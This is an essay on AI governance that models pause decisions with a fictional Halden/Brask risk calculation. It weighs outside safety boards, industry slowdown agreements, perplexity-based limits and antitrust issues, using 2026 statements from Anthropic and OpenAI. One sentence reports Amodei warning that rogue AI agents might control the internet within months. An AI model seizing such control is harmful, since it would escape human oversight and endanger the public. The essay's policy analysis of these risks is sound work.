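Suppose that Halden, the fictional developer, and its only rival, Brask, are both trying to build a new and very powerful kind of model, and that all the danger comes from whichever company builds it first. The chance of a catastrophe is 4% if Halden is first and 12% if Brask is first, because Brask is less careful. Halden has a 60% chance of being first.

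Halden could pause for a year to work on safety. That would cut the risk from its model to 1%, but also its chance of being first to 20%. The total risk is Halden's chance of being first multiplied by the risk from its model, plus Brask's chance of being first multiplied by the risk from Brask's model.

| | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company pauses | 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 12% | 7.2% |
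| Halden pauses and Brask carries on as before | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 12% | 9.8% |
| Halden pauses and Brask becomes more careful | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% | 5.0% |

If Brask carries on as before, Halden's pause raises the risk of a catastrophe by more than a third. In the last row, the only changed assumption is that Brask responds to the pause by halving the risk from its own model, and the pause then lowers the total risk. A smaller reduction would also be enough, as long as Brask's risk falls below 8.75%.

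The argument for carrying on therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a careless rival will ignore a careful developer's pause. But according to GovAI, a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Anthropic answers that its evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Nobody can be confident how rivals would respond, because no leading developer has yet paused for long enough to find out.

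The example also assumes that Halden is the more careful company. Brask's managers may believe that theirs is. If they did the same calculation for Brask, both companies would conclude that they had a duty to keep racing.

Amodei thinks that rivals do respond to good examples. He defended this view in an October 21, 2026 reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticized Anthropic on nine matters, including the rewritten scaling policy, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and the draft bill that had leaked that month. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that by building AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". Amodei calls this strategy the "race to the top" and says it is much more effective for a company at the frontier. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the changes to the scaling policy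 as necessary for flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the bill.

Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. One concerned Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release one for general use until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

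The race to the top is in some tension with Anthropic's case against pausing alone, because the first relies on rivals copying a careful company and the second on their ignoring it. The two are compatible if rivals copy only practices that require little sacrifice or help them recruit. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This could plausibly spread the use of outside evaluators, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to stop training models for a year.

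### Who should decide on a revision?

Republican political theorists object to unilateral revision because they care about who controls the change. They accept that rules can change, since legislatures amend and repeal laws all the time.

The arguments about learning and competition support allowing safety commitments to be revised, but not letting the developer alone decide when to revise them. A regulator can also discover that a test has become useless. Someone outside Halden could do the calculation about Brask and agree that Halden should carry on.

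In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". He was welcoming harsh criticism, which a company can answer or ignore. Pettit uses the same image for good laws, which are stronger because they protect people even when the company would rather not listen.

*Example – A revision that would pass*

Suppose Halden has promised to pause if a model becomes dangerous before its security is ready. This happens while Brask is only a month behind, and Halden wants to be released from the promise.

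Halden publishes the proposed change and its reasons thirty days in advance, and gives its confidential evidence to a public safety board appointed by elected officials. The board hears objections, then approves the change, refuses it or attaches conditions, and publishes its own reasons. Anyone at risk from the model can ask a court to check that the board followed proper procedure. If thirty days is too long to wait, the board can allow a temporary change that expires after two weeks. Halden can tighten its safeguards at any time.

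If Halden has a good case, it can still get what it wants. But people have time to object and know which reasons they have to answer. Halden also has to convince somebody who can refuse, which makes the procedure more than a consultation.

A board of this kind could also help with the incentive that GovAI describes. If the board decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, Halden's reluctance to say so would matter less. Halden would still have a reason to keep awkward evidence from the board, so the board would need its own access to the company's models and records. Ball quotes Amodei's admission that even in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

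GovAI suggests smaller steps that Anthropic could have taken by itself, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or requiring its directors' approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. These steps would make it harder for managers to neglect safety, but they would not satisfy a republican, because the directors are part of the company.

The main drawback of an outside board is that it may be slow or wrong. If the board refused Halden's request and Brask carried on as before, the chance of a catastrophe would be 9.8% instead of 7.2%. Few people would accept that much extra danger to be less dominated, and republicans need not ask them to, since freedom is not the only thing that matters.

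But this supports leaving the decision to Halden only if Halden would judge better than the board. Halden knows more about its own models, but it also stands to make a great deal of money by going ahead. A board that could see Halden's evidence would have much of the same knowledge without the financial interest. The size of the board's advantage would depend on whether it could hire people who understood the evidence.

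### Is competition the real master?

Developers could also object that they have little power. If a company that slows down will lose its investors and staff to a faster rival, perhaps competition is the master and the company is only doing what it must.

If a slave owner's creditors will take his farm unless he gets more work out of his slaves, he can no longer be kind without losing it. But his slaves have gained no control over him. He can still whip them whenever he likes, and the pressure from his creditors may even make him crueller.

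Competition puts outside pressure on a developer, but it is not the kind of external check that Pettit requires. It discourages restraint without reducing the company's ability to expose people to danger. The developer therefore uses its power over the public less benevolently, and that power remains as arbitrary as before.

Competition reduces a company's power over people who can leave. A subscriber who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini, and an engineer with several job offers has less to fear from any one employer. But for bystanders, another competitor is mostly another company that could put them at risk.

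On the republican account, it would also be odd to call competition a master, because competition is not an agent. Each company still decides how to respond to it.

Amodei's list of sacrifices suggests that the leading companies have real choices. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for four months and remained one of the leaders. The more such sacrifices a company can point to, the weaker its claim that its rivals leave it no choice. The leaders also create some of the competitive pressure. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a company that stays in front to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

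### Could developers agree to slow down?

If each company is afraid to slow down alone, they could slow down together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become "relative to people". Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on a series of limits and need adequate safeguards before passing each one.

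An agreement like this needs a way to tell when a model has reached a limit. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between four equally likely possibilities. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the model's loss.

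Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores for 13 models, although he recognised that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

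This acceleration shows how hard it would be to choose the limits. Suppose developers had agreed in 2025 to stop and check their safeguards once loss had fallen by another 0.1. They would have expected this to take about four and a half years at the old rate, but it would take less than eight months at the new one. They would probably have wanted to change the limit, and would have needed a procedure for deciding whether to.

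Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures a model before this later stage of training, in which it learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining, use its computing power for reinforcement learning, and produce a much more capable model with the same loss.

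These are problems with the measure, and a better one might solve them. A more basic difficulty is that, as Kaplan describes the proposal, each lab would adopt the common limits individually, and could presumably drop them individually too. The companies would also have to trust one another, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause may have made that harder. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that the company "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and so damaged future coordination between labs and with governments. It does give Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance.

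An agreement that the companies kept could still make the public much safer. But it would give the public no control, because the companies would choose the limits and could agree among themselves to raise them.

Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk in the United States, where antitrust law restricts deals to supply less than they otherwise would. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might control the internet within half a year, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Within a week, on September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google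 made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from regulators would help.

We have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between companies to slow down for safety. The companies could also use such an agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so. A republican should share this suspicion, since several masters who act together can be harder to resist than several who compete.

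But the suit also shows that the law is easier to use against a slowdown than against a race. Subscribers can complain that they will get less for their money. Someone who fears that developers are moving too fast but has never used a chatbot has paid them nothing and may have no comparable claim.

A statute that set the limits would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another. They would also lose the power to revise the limits. GovAI argued in March 2026 that if Anthropic really believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since circulated its draft bill and Amodei has published his outline for legislation, but the draft bill would have let the government block a model only in extreme cases.

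An American law would still not cover every competitor. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin's article on Amodei's reply. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. If China did not agree to similar limits, the United States would be in Halden's position, and whether a slowdown made people safer would again depend on how China responded.
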